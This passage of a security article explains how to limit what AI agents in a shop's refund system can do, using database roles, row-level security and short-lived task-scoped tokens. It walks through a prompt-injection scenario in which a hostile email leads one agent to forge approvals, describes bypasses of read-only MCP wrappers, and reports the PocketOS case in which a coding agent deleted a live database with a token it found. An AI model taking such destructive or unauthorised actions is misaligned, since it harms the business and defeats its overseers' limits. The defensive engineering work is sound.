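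None of these roles should own a table. According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL documentation, the owner is normally the role that created the table, and at first only that role or a superuser can do anything with it. An administrator cannot take away an owner's right to drop the table or alter its structure. That right comes with ownership, as begriffs open source's *GRANT.7*, a copy of PostgreSQL's manual page on granting permissions, explains, and nobody can grant or revoke it separately. Membership in the owning role has much the same effect. The remedy is to give the tables to a role that cannot log in and has no agents as members:

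```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_owner NOLOGIN;
ALTER TABLE orders OWNER TO shop_owner;  -- likewise the other four

REVOKE DELETE ON customers, orders, refunds,
                 payout_accounts, agent_tasks FROM records;
```

The last statement cuts both Records' own permissions and Intake's reach to 15 pairs. A developer who originally wrote GRANT ALL should also revoke TRUNCATE, because it empties a whole table and is a separate permission from DELETE.

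Revoking the Records agent's delete permission causes little disruption, but it protects the database less than it seems to. The agent can still update all 525,000 existing rows, and setting every order's total to zero would hurt the shop about as much as deleting the orders. The attacker can also still destroy evidence by overwriting the text of the false message in the queue. Staff now have to run a separate job for legitimate deletions, such as when a customer asks the shop to erase their data.

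### Grants by column

Most of the remaining 15 pairs have nothing to do with recording a refund. Records does not need customers' contact details. It needn't touch payout accounts either, if customers change those themselves after signing in to the shop's website and the payment software sends each refund to the account on file. It is easier to revoke everything and grant back what the job requires than to remove permissions one at a time:

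```sql
REVOKE ALL ON customers, orders, refunds,
              payout_accounts, agent_tasks FROM records;

GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, total) ON orders TO records;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, amount), INSERT (order_id, amount)
      ON refunds TO records;
GRANT SELECT ON agent_tasks TO records;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON agent_tasks TO records;
```

The order of these statements matters. If Records still had permission to update all of agent_tasks, the grant on the status column would restrict nothing, because PostgreSQL allows an update if the agent has permission on either the table or the column.

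Records now has 5 pairs. Intake's reach is 6, because Intake can also insert into the queue. The count understates the reduction in exposed rows. Of the 525,000 existing rows, an attacker working through Records can now alter only the 5,000 in the queue, and only their status. Records can also no longer copy customers' details into a message, because it can't read the details or add rows to the queue.

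Column permissions also make the agent's work harder. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user named Alice may read every column of a table except the stored passwords. When she asks for the whole table, the database rejects the entire query instead of leaving out the forbidden column, so she has to name the columns she wants. An agent that writes its own SQL will run into the same error and may waste several attempts on it. New columns also stay out of reach until somebody grants access to them, which is the safer default but will break things after an upgrade. Customers who can't sign in to the website also now need a member of staff to change their payout account.

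### Row-level security

Column grants apply to every row alike, so Intake can still read messages between the other agents. Row-level security adds a condition that each row must meet. Once the table's owner turns it on, PostgreSQL hides every row and refuses every change unless a policy allows it. If the sender and recipient columns in the queue hold role names, three policies are enough:

```sql
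ALTER TABLE agent_tasks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_own ON agent_tasks FOR SELECT
  USING (recipient = current_user);

CREATE POLICY send_as_self ON agent_tasks FOR INSERT
  WITH CHECK (sender = current_user AND status = 'open');

CREATE POLICY close_own ON agent_tasks FOR UPDATE TO records
  USING (recipient = current_user AND status = 'open')
  WITH CHECK (status = 'done');
```

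USING controls which existing rows a role can see or change, and WITH CHECK controls what a new or changed row may contain. The first policy stops Intake from reading Reviewer's approvals, so Intake can no longer copy an approval into a new row and have Records pay the refund twice. The third policy lets Records close a task but not reopen it.

The second policy is the most valuable. The database can identify the login inserting a row, so it can reject a row from Intake that names Reviewer as the sender. This holds even if an attacker has Intake's password. But Intake can still write, under its own name, that Reviewer has approved something. The later discussion of message authentication covers whether Records should act on such a message.

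The number of pairs stays the same, because the policies limit rows and not operations. If 40 open tasks are waiting for Records, an attacker can now change the status of only those 40 rows.

Row-level security can fail silently in ways that ordinary grants do not. In PostgreSQL's example, Alice tries to change the administrator's row, and the database reports zero rows updated instead of an error. An agent might take that for success. A backup that runs under a restricted role could likewise omit rows without warning, though the row_security setting can turn the omission into an error. Superusers bypass the policies, as do roles with a special attribute and normally the table's owner. The policies also don't apply to TRUNCATE. By default, several policies on one table combine with OR, so one overly broad policy can allow access that the stricter ones would deny, unless the owner marks the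 stricter ones as restrictive.

PostgreSQL's documentation advises writing policies that rely on values in the row itself where possible, as the three policies above do. If a policy instead let Research read an order only while an open task mentioned it, the attacker would choose which orders to unlock, because Intake writes the tasks. Policies that consult a second table can also suffer from race conditions. In the documentation's example, an administrator lowers a user named Mallory's clearance and, in the same transaction, writes a secret into a row that Mallory could read before. If Mallory's query is already waiting for that row, it can return the new text, because the database fetches the latest version of the row but checks her clearance as it stood when her query began. Locks can prevent this, but they slow the database down or require extra permissions.

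### A stored procedure for refunds

Records can still insert any number of refunds in a single statement, and it still writes its own SQL. A stored procedure (PostgreSQL calls this kind a function) replaces that freedom with one fixed action. A programmer writes the SQL in advance, and the agent supplies only an order number and an amount:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_writer NOLOGIN;
GRANT INSERT (order_id, amount) ON refunds TO refund_writer;

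CREATE FUNCTION issue_refund(p_order bigint, p_amount numeric)
RETURNS void LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp
AS $$
  INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) VALUES (p_order, p_amount);
$$;

ALTER FUNCTION issue_refund(bigint, numeric) OWNER TO refund_writer;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION issue_refund(bigint, numeric) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION issue_refund(bigint, numeric) TO records;
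REVOKE ALL ON orders, refunds FROM records;
```

SECURITY DEFINER makes the function run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so Records can use it to add a refund without any permission on the refunds table. The function has no parameter for a payout account, so Records can't pass it an account from a false message.

A function of this kind is a deputy with more authority than its caller, like the compiler in Hardy's story, and it can be confused in a similar way. The function refers to "refunds" without naming the table's schema (a named group of tables), so PostgreSQL looks through a list of schemas called the search path, which the caller can normally set. An attacker who can create objects in one of those schemas can plant a lookalike that the function uses by mistake. If the lookalike is a function or operator, it runs the attacker's code with the function owner's permissions.

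CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends setting a fixed search path with the schema for temporary objects last, preventing untrusted users from creating objects in any schema, and revoking the default permission for everyone to run the function. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* likewise calls tight control over who can define objects the strongest protection. The code above also limits the function's owner to inserting into refunds, so a mistake in the function would not expose the other tables.

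Procedures make an agent less flexible, because a programmer has to write, review and maintain a new one for every new task. That is a small burden for a refund desk with a handful of actions. Procedures would suit an analyst's assistant poorly, because its users ask a different question every time. It is better to give that assistant read access to a limited set of columns.

The counts after each step are:

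| After this step | Records' own pairs | Intake's reach | Existing rows open to alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting grants | 20 | 20 | 525,000 |
| No delete | 15 | 15 | 525,000 |
| Grants by column | 5 | 6 | 5,000, status only |
| Row-level security | 5 | 6 | 40, status only |
| Stored procedure | 2, plus issue_refund | 4, plus issue_refund | 40, status only |

The 4 pairs Intake can still reach are select, insert and update on the queue, and select on orders through Research. You could fairly count the insert inside issue_refund as a fifth, because moving an operation into a procedure narrows it but doesn't remove it.

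### Why a read-only rule belongs in the role

The Research agent only ever needs to read orders. Stating this limit in its system prompt won't stop an attacker who controls its output, because that attacker has already got past the prompt. The shop could also put the limit in a wrapper, which is software that receives the agent's SQL and blocks anything that looks like a write. Many wrappers are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

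Wrappers have a poor record of enforcing this rule. Anthropic published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL that ran each query inside a read-only transaction, which blocks writes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how a query could end that transaction early and then write to the database. A researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but didn't fix the published package. In August, people were still downloading that package about 21,000 times a week.

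Amazon Web Services (AWS) had similar trouble with two of its own open-source servers in September 2026. Its server for PostgreSQL checked queries against a list of forbidden inputs. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list was incomplete, and crafted text in user-submitted content could lead to changes in the data. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes a worse gap in the same check that might let an attacker run operating-system commands on the database's host machine. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reported that comments inside a query could defeat the read-only check in its server for MySQL. Read-only modes also failed in a third-party package, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, and in the server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Doris-Mcp-Server package*.

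These failures have different causes, but wrappers that inspect query text all have to predict what the database will do with it. This is difficult because SQL offers many ways to write the same operation, and a list of forbidden inputs is safe only if it is complete. The database itself checks the role's permissions when it carries out each operation, so a role without insert permission can't insert, however the query is phrased.

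AWS draws the same conclusion about its own products. It calls a dedicated role with minimal permissions the "strongest control" for the PostgreSQL server. For the MySQL server, it describes read-only mode as a best-effort safeguard and the database user's permissions as the real boundary. It still recommends a blocklist as a second layer, which is reasonable because a wrapper can catch some mistakes earlier and return a clearer error to the agent.

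AWS also suggests forcing a role's transactions to be read-only. In PostgreSQL, the usual setting for this is only a default that a session can switch off, so it protects against accidents more than attacks. Read-only transactions would not suit Research anyway, because it has to insert its findings into the queue. Ordinary grants can limit Research to select on orders and both select and insert on agent_tasks.

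Datadog's researchers point out that a restricted database user would have blocked the writes in Anthropic's server but not changes to the settings of a shared connection. For example, an attacker could set a time limit of one millisecond, which would make nearly every later query on that connection fail. Opening a new connection for each call prevents this but is slower.

### The PocketOS deletion

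Database roles also don't restrict an agent that can bypass the database. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 (the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database without any attacker being involved.

The company's founder, Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove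 web domains at Railway, its hosting provider, but the token also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface (API). The agent used it to delete the live volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

The agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When asked to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on it. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits have to be built into the token system and the API.

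Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, whom Crane identifies as Railway's head of solutions, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that narrower tokens did exist, but that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and led the customer to the broadest kind.

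Railway's documentation supports part of each account. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment in a project. A token for the staging environment alone could not have accessed live data. But the document doesn't describe any of these three types as limited to certain operations, so Crane's complaint is valid on that point. A token created to manage the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data. Only the tokens that outside applications obtain through OAuth, a standard for delegated access, carry permissions that a user approves.

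Accounts of the recovery conflict mainly because they date from different days. On 25 April Crane reported that the newest usable backup was three months old, that PocketOS had restored it with large gaps, and that after 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover more. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (2026) reports that by 30 April both companies were saying the data had been restored. Reports of a permanent loss are therefore out of date, although the only evidence that nothing is missing is Railway's own statement.

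They also differ about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, said the backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab said the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies for disasters. He didn't say which copy the recovery used.

Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through the API, as it already did for those deleted from its dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. These delays would have turned the PocketOS incident into a brief outage. But they do not narrow the token's permissions, and an attacker with such a token could do plenty of harm without deleting a volume.

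The refund desk could have the same weakness. If Records' software can read a file containing a hosting token, Records can delete the whole database, and so can Intake through Records, whatever the database roles allow. The inventory therefore includes everything that token permits. Moving the token to where agents can't read it is better than trusting them to ignore it, and making any remaining tokens valid for only one task would limit the damage they could do.

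### Harmful writes that a role permits

Roles can't stop Records from issuing a refund that nobody approved, because Records has to be able to issue refunds. If Intake falsely writes that Reviewer has approved $120 on order 7021, Records calls issue_refund(7021, 120) and the database executes the call, as it should. The PocketOS deletion was also a permitted operation.

The objection is correct. As written, issue_refund accepts any amount and Records can call it any number of times, so a thousand false refunds would still pass every permission check described here.

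But most of the damage that an attacker could do at the start is no longer possible:

| Action | With the starting grants | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false record | in any table | a refund, or a message in the queue |
| Change a payout account | any of 50,000 | none |
| Delete rows | any of 525,000 | none |
| Copy secret data | from any table | from orders, through Research |
| Leave misleading text | in any table | in the queue |

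Even the false refund is now worth less to the attacker, because the money goes to the account on file for the order instead of a new account the attacker named, as in the original attack. To profit, the attacker must be a customer with a real order, know such a customer who will share the money, or have taken over a customer's account on the website. Each of these leaves evidence that a bank account named in an email would not.

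The cuts also make the remaining check much easier to write. Before the cuts, software guarding the database would have had to evaluate arbitrary SQL on five tables. Now it only has to check whether one order number and one amount match a real approval, which ordinary code can do without a language model.

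## Issuing credentials limited to one agent and one task

After the cuts to its permissions, Records can still call issue_refund for any order and amount, and its database password doesn't expire. The shop can remove most of this risk by replacing Records' standing permission with a token for each approved refund. Each token covers one order up to a maximum amount, expires within minutes and works only for Records.

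Long-lived keys with broad permissions, such as the token in the PocketOS incident, are a common weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a service that receives a fixed API key can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. The key also contains no information about the task, the person behind it or when the permission should end.

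### An identity for each agent

Before a service issues a token to Records, it must verify that the request comes from Records. A password in a configuration file is poor proof, since anyone who copies the file can pass as Records. Workload identity is the usual replacement, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for it. In a typical installation, a small program on each machine identifies the requesting process, for example by its user account or container image. It then gives the process a private key and a short-lived certificate containing its name, and renews the certificate automatically.

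SPIFFE identifies processes, so if the shop ran all four agents in one process, they would share an identity. Malicious code in that process could then request tokens as any of them. Each agent should run in its own process under its own account, preferably in its own container.

Workload identity limits the key attacker, who can use Intake's stolen key and certificate to pose as Intake but not as Reviewer or Records. The stolen certificate also expires soon after the shop stops renewing it. Workload identity does nothing against the output attacker, because Intake still has a valid key and certificate after it reads a hostile email.

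A certificate also doesn't show what task Records is doing or on whose behalf. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the identity an agent starts with from its authority to perform an action. Records' certificate should allow it to ask for a token but not to make a refund, because a certificate that authorized refunds directly wouldn't be limited to one task.

### A token for one refund

Suppose a customer asks for $60 back on order 88213 and Reviewer agrees. The shop adds two programs, neither of which contains a model. A token service issues tokens. A refund service checks them and is now the only program that can call issue_refund, which makes it an enforcement point. The refund then goes as follows:

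1. Reviewer's model approves the refund through a tool call. Reviewer's software asks the token service for an approval token that covers order 88213 and at most $60.
2. Reviewer's software attaches the approval token to the task it sends to Records.
3. Records' software sends the approval token to the token service, along with proof of Records' identity.
4. The token service returns a refund token that is valid for five minutes.
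5. Records' software sends the refund token and the request to the refund service, which checks them and calls issue_refund(88213, 60).

The refund token has the following contents, which the token service signs:

```json
{
  "iss": "token-service",
  "sub": "reviewer",
  "act": { "sub": "records" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund", "actions": ["create"],
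    "order_id": 88213, "max_amount": 60, "currency": "USD"
  }],
  "jti": "rt-5521",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of Records' public key" }
}
```

Here "sub" is the party that authorised the refund and "act" is the agent that carries it out. "aud" is the one service that should accept the token, and "exp" is 300 seconds after "iat", the time of issue. "cnf" ties the token to Records' key. An ordinary OAuth scope such as "refund.create" contains no order number or amount, so the example uses the structured details provided by Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension.

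The software around each model should attach and remove the tokens so that the models never see them. An injected instruction then can't make a model repeat a token in an email.

The shop also has to remove the permission that the token replaces:

```sql
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION issue_refund(bigint, numeric) FROM records;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION issue_refund(bigint, numeric) TO refund_service;
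```

Intake's original attack now fails even if every model treats its message as true. Intake can still write that Reviewer has approved a refund, and Records may try to pay it, but the refund service rejects the request because Records has no approval token to exchange.

This works only because the token service requires an approval from Reviewer's software. If Records could get a refund token just by requesting one, it would do so whenever Intake deceived it. The rule for who can get a token issued matters more than the token's format.

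The token's $60 limit also applies to each request separately, so a compromised Records that sent one request per second for five minutes would refund 300 × $60 = $18,000 on a single order. The refund service should therefore store the token's identifier ("jti") in the same transaction as the refund and reject any second use. It needs to keep each identifier only until the token expires. If the connection fails after a successful refund, the service will reject Records' retry, so Records needs a way to check whether the first attempt worked.

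Choosing a token's lifetime involves a compromise because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a token can outlive its task or expire partway through. In this design, the five minutes start when Records picks up the task, so time in the queue doesn't count. The approval token has to last longer, perhaps an hour, but only Records can exchange it.

### Audience restriction and sender binding

To use its token, Records has to send it to the refund service. If Records sent a token to a compromised service, that service could try the token elsewhere. Audience restriction prevents this reuse. RFC 8707, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, lets an agent specify the target service when it requests a token. The token service writes that target into the token, and every other service must reject the token. A thief can still use the token at the intended service.

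Sender binding is meant to stop a thief from using a stolen token. Unlike a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, a sender-bound token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. RFC 8705 gets this proof from mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. The service compares the client's certificate with a fingerprint in the token. This works well with SPIFFE because each agent already has a certificate. It is awkward when a proxy decrypts the traffic on the way, because the service is then connected to the proxy instead of the agent.

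*RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, instead defines DPoP, a method that puts the proof in each request. Records' software signs a short statement containing the HTTP method, the service's address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The refund service checks the signature against the key in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log or a connection can't use it because they can't produce a valid statement.

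The signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the order number and amount. A channel attacker inside a decrypting proxy could therefore raise a $45 refund to $60, but couldn't exceed $60 or change the order, because the token service's signature protects those limits.

Sender binding also doesn't protect against malicious code inside the agent's own process, which can use the key as the agent does. Fett and colleagues conclude that there is probably no feasible defence at this level against malicious scripts in web pages. They add that such code could sign statements with future timestamps and send them out with the token for later use. The service can prevent this later use by requiring each statement to include a value the service has only just chosen.

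Fett and colleagues call sender binding the more robust of the two protections and say audience restriction has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. They are not neutral, because they designed DPoP. The difficulty they describe comes from systems with many services, but the refund desk has only one service that accepts refund tokens, so it can easily use both protections.

### Narrowing permissions at each hand-over

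Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a limit can be lost when one agent passes a request to another. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent's tool presents a valid credential to the payment service, which makes the payment. The service can verify who called it, but it cannot detect that an email caused the call or that the user had authorised only reading.

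Every credential in this example is genuine. The read-only limit failed because nothing that reached the payment service contained it.

The remedy is attenuation, which means that each hand-over passes on the same permissions or fewer. If *C*ᵢ is the set of permissions after hand-over *i*, the rule is:

*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ

Gallo shows that since *C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀, no agent in the chain can have a permission that was missing at the start. In the invoice example, *C*₀ only permits reading the inbox, so no later agent can make a payment. A permission dropped along the way can't come back either.

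Suppose the shop allows Reviewer to authorise refunds of up to $200 on any of its 400,000 orders. The approval token narrows this to $60 on order 88213, and the refund token narrows it further to a single request within five minutes. For limits on amounts and times, the subset rule means that a new token may allow only requests that the old permission already allowed. A refund token issued under the $60 approval could therefore have a $45 limit but not a $75 limit.

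The rule allows an agent to pass on every permission it has. It also doesn't cover permissions from outside the chain. Gallo points out that an agent with several credentials may use one unrelated to the current request. If the finance agent has its own permanent payment key, it can use that key, and sender binding won't stop it because the agent is the key's legitimate holder. For the same reason, the shop had to revoke Records' permission to call issue_refund directly.

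Token exchange is one way to apply the rule. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard request in which a program submits one token and asks for another, stating the target service and the scope it wants. The new token can let the program impersonate the original party, so that the service can identify only that party, or it can identify both the program and the original party. The refund desk should use a token that identifies both, because its logs need to show that Records acted on Reviewer's approval.

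The standard leaves several important choices to whoever runs the token service:

- It doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the token service has to enforce the subset rule itself.
- Exchanging a token normally leaves the original valid. A compromised Records could exchange the same approval again after each refund, so the token service should accept each approval only once.
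- Revoking the original doesn't automatically revoke tokens already issued from it.
- A service may allow exchanges without checking who is asking. Anyone who steals a token can then trade it for others.
- Scopes and targets multiply. If an agent asks for "read" and "refund" at both an order service and a refund service, the token covers all four combinations.

Macaroons are tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting the token service. The method relies on a keyed hash (HMAC), a function that is easy to compute with the key but practically impossible to reverse. The token service has a secret key *K* and computes a first value from the token's identifier. Each added restriction, called a caveat, uses the previous value as the key for the next one:

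*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order = 88213")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount ≤ 60")

The agent passes on the identifier, the two restrictions and only the last value, *s*₂. The recipient can add a third restriction by computing *s*₃. It cannot remove the second, because that would require *s*₁, which it can't derive from *s*₂. The refund service, which also holds *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the value it received.

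This makes it impossible to remove a restriction, but an agent can still choose not to add one. The token service has no record of hand-overs it took no part in. A basic macaroon is a bearer token. Any service that holds *K* to check macaroons can also create them. Surapani and colleagues add that restrictions help only if the receiving service understands them. The service should refuse a token with a restriction it doesn't recognise. Macaroons are useful when agents create many short-lived sub-agents, but token exchange is simpler to control for the refund desk, which makes one exchange per refund.

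### What a thief or a compromised agent can still do

| Mechanism | Stops | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | a key attacker on Intake who poses as Reviewer or Records | false messages that Intake sends under its own name |
| Short lifetime | any attacker who uses an old token | use within the five minutes |
| Audience restriction (RFC 8707) | a key or channel attacker who tries the token at another service | use at the refund service |
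| Sender binding (RFC 8705, RFC 9449) | a channel attacker who copies the token, or a key attacker on another agent | code inside Records' own process |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693), with one-use approvals | an output attacker who gets Records to act on an invented approval | a real approval that Reviewer was tricked into giving |
| Macaroon restrictions | a recipient of any kind who tries to widen the token | a holder who passes it on without narrowing it |

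A thief who has only the refund token for order 88213 cannot use it. If the thief also has Records' private key, they can make one refund of up to $60 on that order before the token expires. The money goes to the account on file, so the thief gains nothing unless they are the customer.

An attacker who controls Records' model can do slightly more. If the customer turned out to be owed only $45 after a return fee, Records could still pay the full $60. It could also pay nothing and mark the task as done. Malicious code in Records' process could do this to every task addressed to Records. With 40 approved refunds waiting, it could get 40 tokens, but each would be for an order and amount that Reviewer had approved.

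The attacker's best target is now Reviewer. Intake can write that a parcel never arrived, and if Reviewer accepts this, the token service will issue a valid token. In the worst case, Intake can still cause refunds of up to $200 on any order. A deceived Reviewer could also approve a hundred refunds in a row, because these tokens limit the amount of each refund but not the total.

The token service is a new target too. Anyone with its signing key can issue a token for any refund, so no agent should run on the same machine.

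### The experiments in *Delegation Without Trust*

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) combine these mechanisms in one program and test it. Both work for VotalAI, which sells an agent security product that they say meets the same requirements. They assume that an attacker completely controls an agent's output, and ask whether the agent can then exceed the permissions it was given.

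They consider four threats: a confused deputy, an attacker who steals a token and uses it elsewhere, injected text that leads an agent to acquire or use permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

From these threats they derive eight requirements and compare them with the default settings of four widely used systems. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents, and none of the three meets any of the requirements by default. MCP does somewhat better:

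| Requirement | Threats it addresses | MCP by default |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a human's grant | deputy, sub-agent | partly |
| Each hand-over can only narrow permissions | deputy, escalation, sub-agent | no |
| Tokens work only for their holder | theft | partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | theft, escalation | yes |
| Keys change automatically | theft | partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly everywhere | deputy, sub-agent | partly |
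| A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its chain of hand-overs | all, after the event | no |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | all | partly |

MCP's defaults partly protect against token theft but don't stop the other three threats. The ratings in the last column are open to dispute, because a second table in the same paper rates MCP differently on automatic key changes, revocation and logging.

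The evidence for the four systems also varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. They acknowledge that none of the three toolkits claims to provide authorization. The result is therefore better read as a list of what developers need to add than as evidence of a defect.

They also conclude that no existing standard meets all eight requirements. SPIFFE provides identity, binds credentials to their holder and changes keys automatically, but it doesn't narrow permissions. Macaroons narrow permissions but are only partly bound to their holder. So the researchers wrote a broker, a Python program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It checks every call, and at each hand-over it issues a new short-lived token with narrower permissions, tied to the receiving agent's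 identity.

The broker blocked all four threats, while a baseline that gave every agent the same broad bearer token blocked none. The broker also withstood eleven attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a token issued from a revoked one. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi report this as an assumption of the design, and any sender-bound token has the same limit.

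The result for the confused deputy is weaker than it sounds. The paper defines this threat as one in which the agent is authorised and only the purpose is wrong. The broker checks signatures, revocation, identity and restrictions, none of which reveals a purpose, so it can block only misuse that falls outside the delegated task. For example, a refund that Reviewer was tricked into approving would pass all its checks.

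To measure how far a compromise could spread, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could always perform all 8,100 with the shared bearer token, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The large contrast mostly reflects the set-up. The broker allows exactly the actions in the delegated task, so 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the experimenters generated. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the finding that reach under the broker depends on the task and doesn't grow with the environment. That property is valuable, but it follows from the subset rule without any experiment. The simulation mainly shows that their code applies the rule correctly.

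The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens sent to it. This is weak evidence about the design, because any program that checks signatures correctly will reject such tokens. A real deployment is more likely to fail by giving a valid token to the wrong agent or by misjudging which permission a tool call needs. The experiment tested neither, since its actions were abstract pairs of tools and resources. According to the paper, a production system would have to translate real calls into such pairs accurately.

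The broker tests didn't use a live model. That doesn't undermine the security results, which already assume worst-case behavior from the model. But the tests don't show how often uncompromised agents would fail at their work because a token was too narrow, which an organization would want to know before adopting such a system. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released the code, so others can't yet repeat the tests.

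Delay is unlikely to be an obstacle. On a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4. A token service on another machine would add network delay, but very little compared with the time a model takes to respond. The main burden is running and securing another service.

### MCP's rules and its servers in practice

Many agents reach their databases through MCP, so its rules on tokens affect many systems. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's development kits recently passed 400 million. The 2026-07-28 revision tightened the protocol's authorization rules. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new idea.

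The *Authorization* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) makes authorization optional. If a server on the network uses it, a client must state which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for another. The specification says servers that run on the user's own machine should instead take credentials from their environment, but an attacker looking for keys can usually read them there.

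The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass a client's token on to another service. It only recommends short-lived tokens, so Dantuluri and Sundi overstate their status by counting them as a default. Clients send bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it at the intended server until it expires. The core rules also don't require an agent to narrow its permissions when it hands work to another agent.

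One rule makes an agent's token broader as its task proceeds. When the token doesn't cover an operation, the server can reply with the scope it needs. The agent should then request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it had requested before. For example, an agent that reads orders, then makes a refund and then looks up a customer ends up with a token for all three. Tabata explains that this helps with long tasks that need more permissions as they proceed. However, an attacker who compromises the agent late in a task gets all the permissions it has accumulated. A token service can avoid this by issuing a separate token for each task and refusing to combine scopes.

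Many servers don't get as far as these rules. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two security search engines to find candidates on the public internet and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
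| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The first row probably looks worse than it is. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 are not a random sample, because the researchers kept only servers that let new clients register themselves automatically, then removed duplicates and those they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. The better-protected servers were probably among those removed. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6%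 of the 119. The July revision has since deprecated this kind of registration but still includes it for compatibility with older systems.

Of the 7,973 servers in the study, 69.55% either check no credentials or accept a fixed key, so narrow, short-lived tokens are still unusual. The study doesn't show how many servers limit a token to one task.

Standards for delegation between agents are at an even earlier stage. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF in April, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing standards provide the parts but no consistent way to record which agent is acting for whom. The draft would put three separate identities in each token: the registered client, the party that gave permission and the agent using that permission. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard, and expires on 1 November 2026 unless renewed.

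The lack of a standard matters most when agents from different companies work together, because each company has to understand the other's tokens. The shop runs its own agents, token service and refund service, so it can choose a format now and change it later.

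## Authenticating messages between agents

The token service acts only on Reviewer's approval, and Reviewer decides based on messages. If Reviewer receives a message in Research's name saying that a parcel never arrived, the system has to check whether Research wrote it and whether anyone changed it in transit.

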